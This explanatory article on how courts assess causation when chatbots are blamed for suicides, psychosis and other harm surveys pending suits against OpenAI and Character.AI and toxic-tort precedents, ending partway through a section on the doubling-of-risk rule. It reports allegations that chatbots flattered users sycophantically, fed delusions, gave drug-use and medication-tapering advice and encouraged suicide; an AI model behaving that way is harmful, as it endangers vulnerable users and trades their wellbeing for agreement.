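# Proving that an AI system caused psychological or behavioral harm to a user

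## What has to be proved when a chatbot is blamed for harming a user?

A chatbot injury claim is a lawsuit or enforcement action alleging that a conversational AI system damaged a user's mind or changed their behavior for the worse. American families filed the first wrongful-death suit of this kind in October 2024. By December 2026 dozens more had followed, over suicides, delusions, self-injury and killings, and several governments had opened cases of their own. The claims rest mostly on long-established areas of law, such as product liability, negligence and consumer protection. Causation is the hardest part to prove. A transcript may record months of conversation with a chatbot before a user's death, but the user also had a medical history, a family, a school or a job, and perhaps other reasons for despair. The claimant has to show that the chatbot made a large enough difference to be treated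 as a legal cause of the harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, according to *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her claims were strict product liability (liability for a defective product, with no need to prove carelessness), negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and a violation of Florida's consumer-protection statute.

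The defendants moved to dismiss. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In May 2025 the federal court in Florida denied the motion in part and let the product claims proceed. Claims against an upstream technology provider also proceeded, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

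Two of the rulings have shaped later cases. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service and so fell outside product liability law. The court treated it as a product for these claims because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The company also argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive. The court let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output is protected speech. It left that question open, so the ruling is narrower than the headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests.

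The parties then settled, so no judge or jury weighed evidence on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. *Garcia* is good authority that a family's claim of this sort can survive a motion to dismiss, but not on causation. Neither side can fairly cite the settlement as proof, since companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

### The causal chain and the burden of proof

If *Garcia* had gone to trial, the mother would have needed to prove that the system did something, that what it did changed what the user believed, felt or chose, and that this change led to an injury the law recognizes.

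The links require different evidence, and some are harder to prove than others. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports on a suit that Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, brought over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. Chat logs can settle most of the first link, and nobody disputes the death. The middle link is disputed, and to prove it Habib must show that the conversations moved his son toward suicide and did not merely record that he was already heading there.

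Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a given kind of harm in people, from specific causation, which is whether it caused the harm to the particular person in the case. A claimant normally has to prove both. A transcript full of alarming replies proves little if such replies never make anyone ill, and even if they can, something else may have caused this user's harm.

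How much general causation matters depends on the claim. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Their lawyers don't need new research on chatbots to show that withdrawing such a drug can kill. But lawyers who claim that talking to a chatbot made someone psychotic have to establish that such conversations can cause psychosis at all.

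The oldest test for specific causation is but-for cause, meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. One injury can have many but-for causes. Sam Nelson, a California student, died in May 2025 after a night of drinking and drug use. According to The Star, his mother at first blamed the drugs, then found the detailed advice on drug use that ChatGPT had been giving him. If he would have taken less, or nothing, without the advice, then the advice and the drugs are both but-for causes of his death.

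California juries, which may hear most of the pending cases, apply a differently worded test. They decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially, though it need not be the only cause. The state's standard jury instruction generally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so plaintiffs generally still have to prove but-for causation. The main exception is when two causes were each sufficient alone to produce the harm.

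A claimant does not have to identify a single cause of the harm, but does have to show what would have happened without the chatbot. Eric Goldman, a technology-law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Times that most of the suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allege complex psychological effects, and that trying to "reverse-engineer a single cause is just not possible in most cases." This seems right about minds, and it raises a problem even under the less demanding legal test. If nobody can separate the influences on a suicidal person, nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without one of them.

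The last element to prove is proximate cause, the legal limit on responsibility for consequences that are too remote or unforeseeable. A defendant can invoke this limit even after conceding every factual link. OpenAI disputes foreseeability in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The problem is more acute in suicide cases because the last act in the causal chain is the user's own.

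A civil claimant must prove all this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not (a probability above 50 percent). Prosecutors must meet a far higher standard, as must civil plaintiffs in California on some points if they want punitive damages. Under the ordinary civil standard, a jury should award full damages if it puts the probability of causation at 55 percent, and nothing if it puts it at 45 percent.

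The standard can produce an odd result when a claim depends on a chain of inferences. Suppose a juror thinks each of three links is 70 percent likely, independently of the others. Each link meets the standard, but the probability that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. American courts generally tell jurors to consider the elements one at a time and do not ask them to multiply the probabilities, so this claimant would probably win. Scholars of evidence law have argued about this puzzle for decades without settling it.

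### What counts as the exposure

Before any of these tests can be applied, the claimant has to say what caused the harm. Epidemiologists call this the exposure, and in chatbot cases it can mean at least three things: using a chatbot at all, using a particular version or design feature, or reading particular replies. The lawyers who asked California to coordinate the first suits against OpenAI blamed both chatbots in general and one version in particular. In their petition, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they assert that ChatGPT "and analogous AI chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users." A few pages later, they narrow the exposure to one model, GPT-4o, and list its features: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a push toward longer conversations, round-the-clock availability, and heightened sycophancy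 (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests).

If the exposure is chatbot use as such, researchers can try to use surveys and health records to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots. This comparison is poorly suited to these cases. People may turn to chatbots because they are already distressed, so the illness may explain the use. The petition cites more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, and the average effect over so many people could be zero, or even beneficial, while a few were badly hurt. The comparison also does not test what the plaintiff must show in a design-defect claim, which is that the *defect* caused the injury. If a well-designed chatbot would have led to the same death, the claim fails, however much the user relied on it.

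A claim fits the law better when it names a version or a feature. The comparison is then between the model as sold and the same model without the feature. Good evidence would include experiments that randomly assign people to one version or the other, or complaint rates before and after an update. All eight suits in the petition allege harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025, which gives the experts a defined product and period to study. OpenAI released that model in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Much of the useful data is on the company's servers, so plaintiffs will depend on discovery, the compelled exchange of documents before trial.

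The narrowest claim is that a single reply caused the harm. Proving it requires establishing what this user would have done that night if the model had refused or had pointed to a crisis line. Population studies cannot establish that for one person, so the evidence is the transcript, its timing, the memories of people who knew the user, and a clinician's reconstruction.

The companies' other defenses push plaintiffs toward blaming a chatbot's design, even if another exposure would be easier to prove. The product ruling in *Garcia* relied on design features. A claim that attacks the content of a reply invites a free-speech defense, and perhaps one under Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from suits over content that third parties supply. So the complaints present bad outputs as the result of bad design, a shift that K&L Gates also observes. Yet the evidence most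 likely to move a jury is a particular reply, so the plaintiff must also show that the design feature made that reply more likely. National Law Review points out the difficulty, citing an April 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers do not know precisely why a generative model produces the words it does. This mostly hurts plaintiffs, who carry most of the burden of proof. Experts might get around the problem by rerunning a conversation many times on versions of the chatbot with and without the feature and counting the harmful replies.

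### Which harms count

Death and bodily injury raise the fewest difficulties. A wrongful-death action compensates the survivors for what they lost, and a survival action continues the claim the dead person would have had. Five of the eight suits in the California petition combine the two. Living users brought the other three. Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin allege delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts, and Allan Brooks alleges delusional disorder alone.

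American courts have long restricted recovery for emotional harm without physical injury, and claims like Brooks's come close to those limits. Judges impose them because distress is common, hard to verify and potentially unlimited in the number of people who feel it. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid negligently causing emotional distress. The claimant must show that the defendant breached some other duty, and with rare exceptions that breach must have threatened physical injury. Florida's traditional "impact rule" is stricter and requires, with exceptions, that the distress result from injuries suffered in a physical impact.

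Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a Californian who sues over the shock of another person's injury must be a close relative who was present when the injury happened and understood then that the victim was being harmed. A parent who finds the chat logs a week later fails that test, though the wrongful-death claim remains. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress avoids some of these limits, but it requires outrageous conduct that was deliberate or reckless.

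It is unsettled whether a chatbot-related psychosis counts as illness or as upset. Delusional disorder is an established diagnosis, and a psychotic episode that ends in hospital looks much more like illness than upset. But the petition's label, "AI-related delusional disorder", is not in the standard psychiatric manual, and the defense will surely point that out. Dependence, months of lost time, or a false belief that never becomes an illness will seldom support tort damages on their own.

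An existing illness does not bar a claim. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Defendants are liable for the harm they cause even if the victim was unusually fragile. But they owe damages only for the worsening, so the man's experts will have to estimate how his illness would have progressed without the chatbot.

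### Private plaintiffs, states and European regulators

Governments can avoid much of this, because the statutes they enforce ask different questions.

| Who brings the case | What they must show | What they can usually leave unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private plaintiff in a US injury suit | A defect, carelessness or other wrong; a recognized injury to an identified person; a causal link between them | That the chatbot was the only cause |
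| US state attorney general under a consumer-protection law | Deception (a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices), or unfairness as the state defines it | That the practice injured any particular person |
| European regulator | Under consumer law, a practice likely to distort consumers' decisions materially; under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, a technique that materially distorts behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | That the harm has already happened |

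The easier proof leads to a different remedy. A state can win penalties and an order to change the product, as the states now suing OpenAI hope to, but winning would not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. When a government seeks money to compensate injured people, it tends to face the question of whether the product caused each person's injury again.

### The litigation in December 2026

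Most of the private suits have been coordinated before one judge for evidence-gathering and motions, but each plaintiff must still prove causation separately. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death led to the first of the suits, opposed it. The petitioners' lawyers expected the first eight cases to require depositions from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The main precedent they cited was a 1992 decision favoring the coordination of some 600 breast-implant suits, even though the manufacturers and injuries differed.

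In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen chatbot-harm suits could become 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By December 1 there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. Three suits that the nonprofit Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, including Habib's, show how the legal theories have widened. They allege product liability and negligence, but also invasion of privacy, manslaughter, and deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide, according to Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*. In several of the earlier suits, the criminal-law terms support a theory of negligence per se, in which showing that the defendant broke a statute takes the place of proving carelessness, though the plaintiff still has to prove causation.

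OpenAI denies that its technology caused Raine's death. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service and that the family's demand that the chatbot not discuss self-harm would violate the First Amendment. Other cases are in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The ruling did not address causation. The dispute was over whether a parallel suit for the mother's estate made this one improper, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

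Character Technologies, short of money, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and is looking for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private suits against the debtor and makes the plaintiffs creditors, so another early trial on causation is less likely. States have more freedom than private plaintiffs to keep enforcing their laws. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general warned the court that any sale must deal with child safety and users' data, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports from the docket.

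No court is publicly known to have found a chatbot maker liable for a user's psychological injury or death. It was still an open question whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the San Francisco proceedings on December 1, 2026.

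## How do courts decide whether an exposure can cause an illness?

Judges have almost no causation rulings from chatbot cases to follow, so they will probably borrow from toxic-tort law, the rules American courts developed for claims that a drug, chemical or pollutant made someone ill. Under those rules, a plaintiff must prove general causation before specific causation. In mass litigation, a judge often considers general causation alone, for hundreds of suits at once. If the plaintiffs' experts fail at that stage, all the suits usually end before a jury hears what happened to any one plaintiff.

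### Why the proof has two steps

Someone who breaks a leg in a car crash doesn't need an expert to testify that crashes can break legs. The cause of an illness is harder to prove, because most of the diseases that people blame on chemicals and drugs also occur without them. Some railway workers who breathed diesel exhaust get lymphoma, but so do some people without that exposure, and the tumors usually look the same. Researchers can only compare how often lymphoma occurs in groups with more and less exposure. Such a comparison may help establish that exhaust can cause lymphoma, but a worker who sues also needs separate evidence that it caused their own case, since they might have fallen ill anyway.

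Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, is so rare in people who never breathed asbestos that the diagnosis is itself strong evidence of the cause. Lawyers call this a signature disease, and the parties in a mesothelioma case mostly argue over whose asbestos the plaintiff was exposed to. Suicide, depression and psychosis are far from signature diseases, because they long predate chatbots and have many known causes. A label like "AI-related delusional disorder" makes a plaintiff's condition sound like a signature disease, but it would be one only if it had a pattern of symptoms that clinicians hardly ever see in people who don't use chatbots.

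Judges also examine general causation more closely when the science is unsettled. Nobody seriously disputes that benzene causes some cancers, so a benzene plaintiff can establish general causation quickly.

### How judges screen experts

General causation nearly always depends on expert witnesses, and the judge decides whether the jury will hear them. In federal court the main precedent is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a suit over two boys born with limb defects after their mothers took the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. The Supreme Court dropped an older test that required a method to be generally accepted among scientists, and told trial judges to assess reliability themselves. They may consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method errs and whether other scientists accept it. Federal judges in California also consider whether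 experts formed their opinions through independent research or for the lawsuit.

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to examine an expert's methods and leave the conclusions to the jury. Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner*, the Court made that distinction much less clear. An electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received huge doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." Since then, most disputes over general causation have been about whether the data support the expert's opinion closely enough.

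Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, changed in December 2023. The side offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the jury, is based on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The drafters thought that too many judges had been admitting weak testimony and leaving juries to assess it. Because the standard applies to the expert's reliability, a judge can still admit an expert whose conclusion the judge thinks is probably wrong.

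Most of the chatbot suits are in California's state courts, where the leading case on expert testimony is *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, an accountant estimated that a dental-implant company had lost between $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits, though its annual profit had peaked at $101,000. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the state's supreme court agreed. Under *Sargon*, judges should exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, if it rests on material experts can't reasonably use, or if the material doesn't support it. They may not choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies. *Sargon* also adopted *Joiner*'s analytical gap, so the state and federal tests overlap a good deal. Courts also applied *Sargon* to the experts in California's social media trials.

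### *Garner* and *Onglyza*

Two California appeals show what expert testimony *Sargon* allows. Melvin Garner worked on trains for about four decades and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in 2014. His son sued the railway, BNSF, with three experts who blamed diesel exhaust. The trial judge excluded all three because no study linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The California Court of Appeal reversed in *Garner v. BNSF Railway Company* (2024). It held that experts don't need a study that states their exact conclusion, because studies report associations and someone then has to judge whether an association is causal. Garner's experts had evidence that exhaust damages DNA throughout the body, that it contains benzene, and that some studies had found more lymphomas among exposed workers. The court also quoted an earlier federal decision: "The first several victims of a new toxic tort should not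 be barred" from court because the medical literature is unfinished.

Chatbot plaintiffs will often quote that line, but a different panel of the California Court of Appeal had been less favorable to plaintiffs a year earlier, in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023). Patients in that case blamed their heart failure on the diabetes drug saxagliptin. They had a randomized trial of the product itself, which Garner lacked. Among the trial's 16,492 patients, 3.5 percent of those on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent of those on placebo.

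That outcome was one of ten secondary outcomes in the trial and the only one with a statistically significant difference. If the drug affected none of the ten and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would still reach significance at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The investigators warned that the finding might be a false positive. Later observational studies found no such link, and neither did the manufacturers' pooled analysis of 20 other trials. The plaintiffs' cardiologist agreed that the finding needed replication but relied on it anyway. He stretched the Bradford Hill considerations, nine points that experts use to judge whether an association is causal, to fit it. To show consistent findings across several studies, he counted the different groups of patients within the one trial.

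The rulings are compatible. An expert may fill a gap in the proof by reasoning from several kinds of evidence, but can't rely on one unconfirmed result while ignoring what contradicts it. *Garner* is a weaker precedent for chatbot plaintiffs than it looks. The son sued under a federal statute that makes railways liable if their negligence played any part in an injury, however small, and BNSF gave the trial judge no scientific evidence to rebut the experts, which OpenAI probably would.

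### Acetaminophen, autism and ADHD

More than 500 families claim that taking acetaminophen (sold as Tylenol) during pregnancy caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. Many studies had examined this exposure directly, and some had found an association. But in the trial judge's view, the families lacked a reliable basis for inferring that the exposure caused the disorders.

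Judge Denise Cote (2023), in *In re Acetaminophen*, excluded all five of the plaintiffs' general-causation experts. She called each of them "eminently qualified," according to Winston & Strawn's commentary *In re Acetaminophen MDL Court Highlights the Significance of Regulator and Medical*, but found that they had used the data selectively and had responded weakly to the problem of genetic confounding. Autism and ADHD run in families, and a mother who carries some of the same genes may also have more pain and take more painkillers. The genes would then produce an association even if the drug were harmless. Researchers can check this by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. A Swedish study of nearly 2.5 million children, published in *JAMA* in 2024, found a slightly higher risk of both conditions among exposed children, but the difference disappeared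 when the researchers compared siblings. Cote (2024) later excluded a sixth expert, who had addressed ADHD.

On July 13, 2026, the federal appeals court in New York undid much of this in *Rutledge v. Walgreen*. According to Verus' *Litigation Update*, it held that Cote had gone too far in excluding three of the experts, whose conclusions it considered permissible readings of evidence on which scientists can reasonably disagree. It upheld the exclusion of two others. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Vacates Expert Exclusions, Restores Suits In Acetaminophen-Autism MDL* (2026) counts four vacated rulings, apparently because the sixth expert's exclusion must also be reconsidered. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* explains that the court told judges to "strike a middle-ground" between closely examining how experts apply their methods and deferring to legitimate scientific disagreement. The court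 refused to rehear the case that autumn, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*.

Defense lawyers dislike the decision. In *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, Alexander (2026) argues that the court should have asked whether the experts applied their methods reliably, which the 2023 amendment stressed, rather than whether the methods were generally accepted. The criticism seems fair, because almost any expert can name a respectable method. But the court did not hold that acetaminophen causes autism, and the families still have to persuade a jury.

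Confounding by existing illness will also be a problem in chatbot cases. *Rutledge* would help plaintiffs whose experts have a contested but defensible answer to that problem. The ruling doesn't bind the federal courts in California, where the appeals court held in 2025 that judges should not presume expert testimony admissible.

### Baby food

The second brain-related failure is *In re Baby Food Products Liability Litigation* (N.D. Cal. February 2026), in which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley considered claims that lead and arsenic in baby food had caused autism and ADHD. The plaintiffs' experts could cite no study of whether baby food, or any food, can cause either condition, so they had to build the link themselves. They estimated how much of each company's food children eat, how much metal it contains, how much of that metal the body absorbs, and whether that amount can cause the disorder.

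The argument failed at the first estimate. The plaintiffs' lawyers had written the sample menus, and nobody explained how they chose the foods. One menu used 24 of a company's 103 products. Another had a child eating the same blueberry and purple-carrot snack every day for two and a half years. The dietician who vouched for the menus called a diet plausible if at least one child in the United States might eat it. The exposure scientist based her figures on these menus. After she corrected errors and added new data, her estimate of infants' average daily lead intake from one company's products fell from 26.4 micrograms to 6.52. The causation experts said their opinions hadn't changed, but didn't explain why.

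Better estimates of what the children ate would not have saved the experts' opinions. Two of the four main studies on lead and autism measured lead in mothers' blood during pregnancy, but babies eat baby food after birth. The other two found significant associations in children between lead and autistic traits on a questionnaire, but neither found one with diagnosed autism. Corley wouldn't let the experts treat a prenatal exposure as a postnatal one, or a trait as a diagnosis. She did admit a neurologist's testimony that the metals could plausibly contribute to such disorders, but he offered no opinion that the baby food caused them.

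Lawyers in chatbot cases could easily make the same mistakes. A test conversation scripted by the plaintiff's lawyers is like the menu, unless an expert can justify the prompts as typical of what real users write. Higher scores for loneliness or odd beliefs in an experiment fall short of psychosis, just as the questionnaire results fell short of autism.

Corley also distinguished the baby-food case from the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup. Roundup's active ingredient is man-made, so studies of people exposed to it were studies of the defendant's product. Lead comes from many sources, so the baby-food plaintiffs had to separate the companies' contribution from the rest. People also get flattery and bad advice from many sources, so research on the general effects of flattery would probably not be enough without evidence of what the chatbot at issue adds.

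Chatbot plaintiffs have a much easier time documenting exposure, because a chat log may preserve every word the user read, with timestamps, whereas nobody recorded what the children ate.

### Drugs and suicide

The closest medical precedent is litigation over drugs that allegedly made patients suicidal. The injury is the same as in many chatbot suits, the patients were often already ill, and they carried out the final act themselves.

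Neurontin is Pfizer's brand of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribed widely for pain and mood disorders. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 199 placebo-controlled trials of eleven epilepsy drugs. About 0.4 percent of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, against about 0.2 percent of those on placebo. Four patients on the drugs died by suicide and none on placebo, too few to support a conclusion. Pfizer objected that gabapentin's own trials had only a handful of events and showed no significant increase. In 2009 Judge Patti Saris of the federal court in Massachusetts still admitted testimony from the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. They had combined the FDA's pooled result with a proposed mechanism in brain chemistry and with reports of patients whose symptoms eased when they stopped the drug and came back when they resumed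 it.

That ruling let the families go to trial, but none of the first three won a verdict. One withdrew partway through, another settled, and the third lost when a Nashville jury found for Pfizer in 2010.

*Dolin v. GlaxoSmithKline* went better for the plaintiff, at least at first. Stewart Dolin, a 57-year-old Chicago lawyer, died by suicide in 2010 shortly after starting a generic version of the antidepressant Paxil. GlaxoSmithKline, which makes Paxil, had analyzed its own trials in adults with major depression and found suicidal behavior in 11 of 3,455 patients on the drug and 1 of 1,978 on placebo. The rate was about six times as high on the drug, although one more event in the placebo group would have halved that ratio. All twelve were attempts that the patients survived, and eight of the eleven on the drug involved people aged 30 or younger. The company argued that these results had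 little relevance to a man of 57, and noted that the FDA's pooled analysis of antidepressants had found no increased risk in adults over 24. The court let his widow's experts testify that the drug can cause suicide in older adults too, and in 2017 a jury awarded her $3 million.

She never collected it because an appeals court threw out the verdict in 2018. The FDA had turned down the company's request to add a Paxil-specific warning for adults, and the judges concluded that federal law therefore barred the claim. They didn't reject the jury's finding on causation. No agency approves the warnings on a chatbot, so OpenAI can't use that defense.

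Other antidepressant plaintiffs never reached a jury. In *Miller v. Pfizer*, the parents of a 13-year-old boy blamed his suicide on Zoloft. A federal judge in Kansas appointed two independent experts, who criticized the methods of the parents' main witness, the psychiatrist David Healy. The judge excluded Healy's testimony in 2002, and an appeals court agreed in early 2004. Later that year the FDA ordered its strongest warning on antidepressants for children, after pooled trials found suicidal thoughts or behavior in 4 percent of young patients on the drugs and 2 percent on placebo. These data would have made general causation much easier to argue, though they would not have proved that Zoloft caused this boy's death. The first families to sue over chatbots may also lose shortly before better evidence becomes available.

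In both *Neurontin* and *Dolin*, the plaintiffs relied on placebo-controlled trials that companies had run largely to satisfy regulators. Random assignment answers the objection that people who take a drug may already have been sicker than those who don't. No regulator requires such trials before a chatbot is released. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in suicidal thoughts or behavior from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, researchers would need roughly 12,000 people in each group. That is beyond most university budgets. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find enough people, but it would face a serious ethical problem if it suspected that one version of the chatbot was dangerous.

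In the *Neurontin* ruling, Saris also let experts reason from suicidal thoughts and behavior to suicide, while in the baby-food order Corley refused to let them reason from autistic traits to autism. The rulings may differ because suicidal thinking commonly precedes suicide, whereas many children with some autistic traits never have autism. Chatbot plaintiffs who rely on experiments should expect to defend a similar inference from the outcome measured to the harm alleged, which will be easier if the experiment measured suicidal thoughts than if it measured loneliness.

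### Dose and threshold

In toxicology, dose means how much of a substance a person takes in, and a threshold is the amount below which it does no harm. Defendants often argue that an expert who can't name the harmful dose can't prove general causation. BP made this argument against Floyd Ruffin, who spent five months cleaning up the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and later developed prostate cancer.

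In *Ruffin v. BP Exploration & Production*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) rejected BP's rule. Writing for the federal appeals court in New Orleans, she said an expert must show that the chemical can cause the disease at levels a person could realistically encounter, but need not produce a number. The opinion replaced one from 2025 that had also rejected the rule. Defense lawyers had complained about the earlier version, and Faegre Drinker's *Fifth Circuit Clouds Threshold Dose Analysis in Ruffin v. BP* (2025) argued that a plaintiff's exposure must at least exceed the minimum harmful level. California's courts are no stricter. In *Garner*, the California Court of Appeal accepted experts who thought that any amount of diesel exhaust adds some risk and that larger amounts add more.

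So a chatbot plaintiff probably won't have to prove that psychosis begins at a certain number of messages, but the expert will need some measure of dose. Counting the replies that endorsed a delusion or discouraged the user from seeking help would be better than measuring time spent talking to the chatbot, because a single reply at a vulnerable moment may matter far more than a thousand messages about recipes. Researchers would have to set the counting rules in advance and apply them without knowing which users came to harm. Otherwise, they could be accused of cherry-picking, as the lawyers in the baby-food litigation were.

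Chatbot users decide how much they use the product, unlike participants in a drug trial, whose dose is set by investigators. A person who is becoming manic may write to a chatbot all night because of the mania. Harm that rises with exposure is good evidence of causation in toxicology, but with chatbots it is weak evidence unless the logs and medical records show that the heavy use came before the symptoms, or an experiment assigns people to different amounts of use.

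### Mechanism, mixtures and changing versions

The mechanism by which an exposure causes harm doesn't have to be chemical. An expert might propose that a chatbot's constant agreement removes the doubts that friends would have raised about a false belief, or that nightly conversations deprive a vulnerable user of sleep. These hypotheses are reasonable, but a court may also expect the expert to examine whether existing data support them. In *Onglyza*, the California Court of Appeal faulted the expert for not doing this with his own hypotheses.

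The chemical model fits chatbots worst in one respect, which is that users don't all receive the same exposure. Every patient on a given dose of paroxetine takes the same molecule, but two people using ChatGPT on the same day receive different replies, partly because they wrote different prompts. Each plaintiff therefore helped to produce the exposure. The company being sued will argue that no general statement about such a product can be true.

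*Ruffin* is a useful guide because oil, like chatbot output, varies. Ruffin's expert blamed a family of more than 200 compounds, of which he thought probably only one was a proven human carcinogen. The mixture varied even between samples from the same spill, and the expert never established that Ruffin was exposed to that one compound. He also didn't firmly link it to prostate cancer rather than cancer in general. Elrod therefore upheld his exclusion, even though she had rejected BP's rule about dose. A chatbot plaintiff should be able to avoid the first failure by finding the harmful ingredient in the chat log, such as sycophantic replies to delusional messages. The second is harder to avoid, because the expert still needs evidence that this ingredient can cause psychosis or suicide, and linking it to "mental harm" would be as vague as linking a compound to "cancer."

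Updates complicate the proof further. If each version counts as a new product, a study of one model proves little about the next, and the research may never catch up. Companies can cite the saxagliptin investigators, who warned against assuming that similar drugs share an effect. Plaintiffs can answer with *Neurontin*, where the judge accepted evidence pooled from eleven different drugs. The plaintiffs' argument will probably succeed only if their experts rerun the same conversations on each version and show that the versions behave alike in the way that matters. They would need working copies of the old versions, including the retired GPT-4o as it was in April 2025, which will probably require the company's cooperation or a court order.

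## How do epidemiologists get from a statistical link to a probability of causation?

The experts in the drug and chemical cases mostly compared how often an illness occurs in two groups, but a jury has to decide what happened to one person. Epidemiologists have a short formula that appears to turn the group comparison into a probability for that person, and some American courts have based a rule on it. Several prominent epidemiologists think the rule is a mistake, and their objections are fairly strong in chatbot cases.

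### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

In a hypothetical study, researchers follow 10,000 heavy chatbot users and 10,000 similar non-users for ten years and count the first episodes of psychosis in each group.

| Group | People | Cases in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed (heavy users) | 10,000 | 30 |
| Unexposed | 10,000 | 20 |
| Excess among the exposed | | 10 |

Relative risk is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people, here 30/20, or 1.5. Based on the unexposed group's rate, we would expect 20 cases among users without the chatbot, so 10 of their 30 cases are excess cases. The attributable fraction is the excess as a share of all cases among exposed people, which is (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or one third.

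Neither figure shows how common the harm is. In this example, heavy use adds one case per 1,000 people over a decade, but the relative risk would also be 1.5 if the rates were 3 and 2 per million.

The doubling-of-risk rule is based on the assumption that, if nothing distinguishes the 30 sick users from one another, the attributable fraction is the chance that any one of them would have stayed well without the chatbot. Here that chance is one in three, so each of them would lose in court. At a relative risk of exactly 2, half the exposed cases are excess. Above 2, more than half are, so under the rule the chatbot is "more likely than not" the cause in each case.

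### How courts use the doubling rule

The rule became prominent in suits over the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which some recipients blamed for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California held that a plaintiff met the burden of proof if the relative risk was above 2 for cases that began about as long after vaccination as the plaintiff's did. Tortini (2011), defense-side lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog, collects this and many later rulings.

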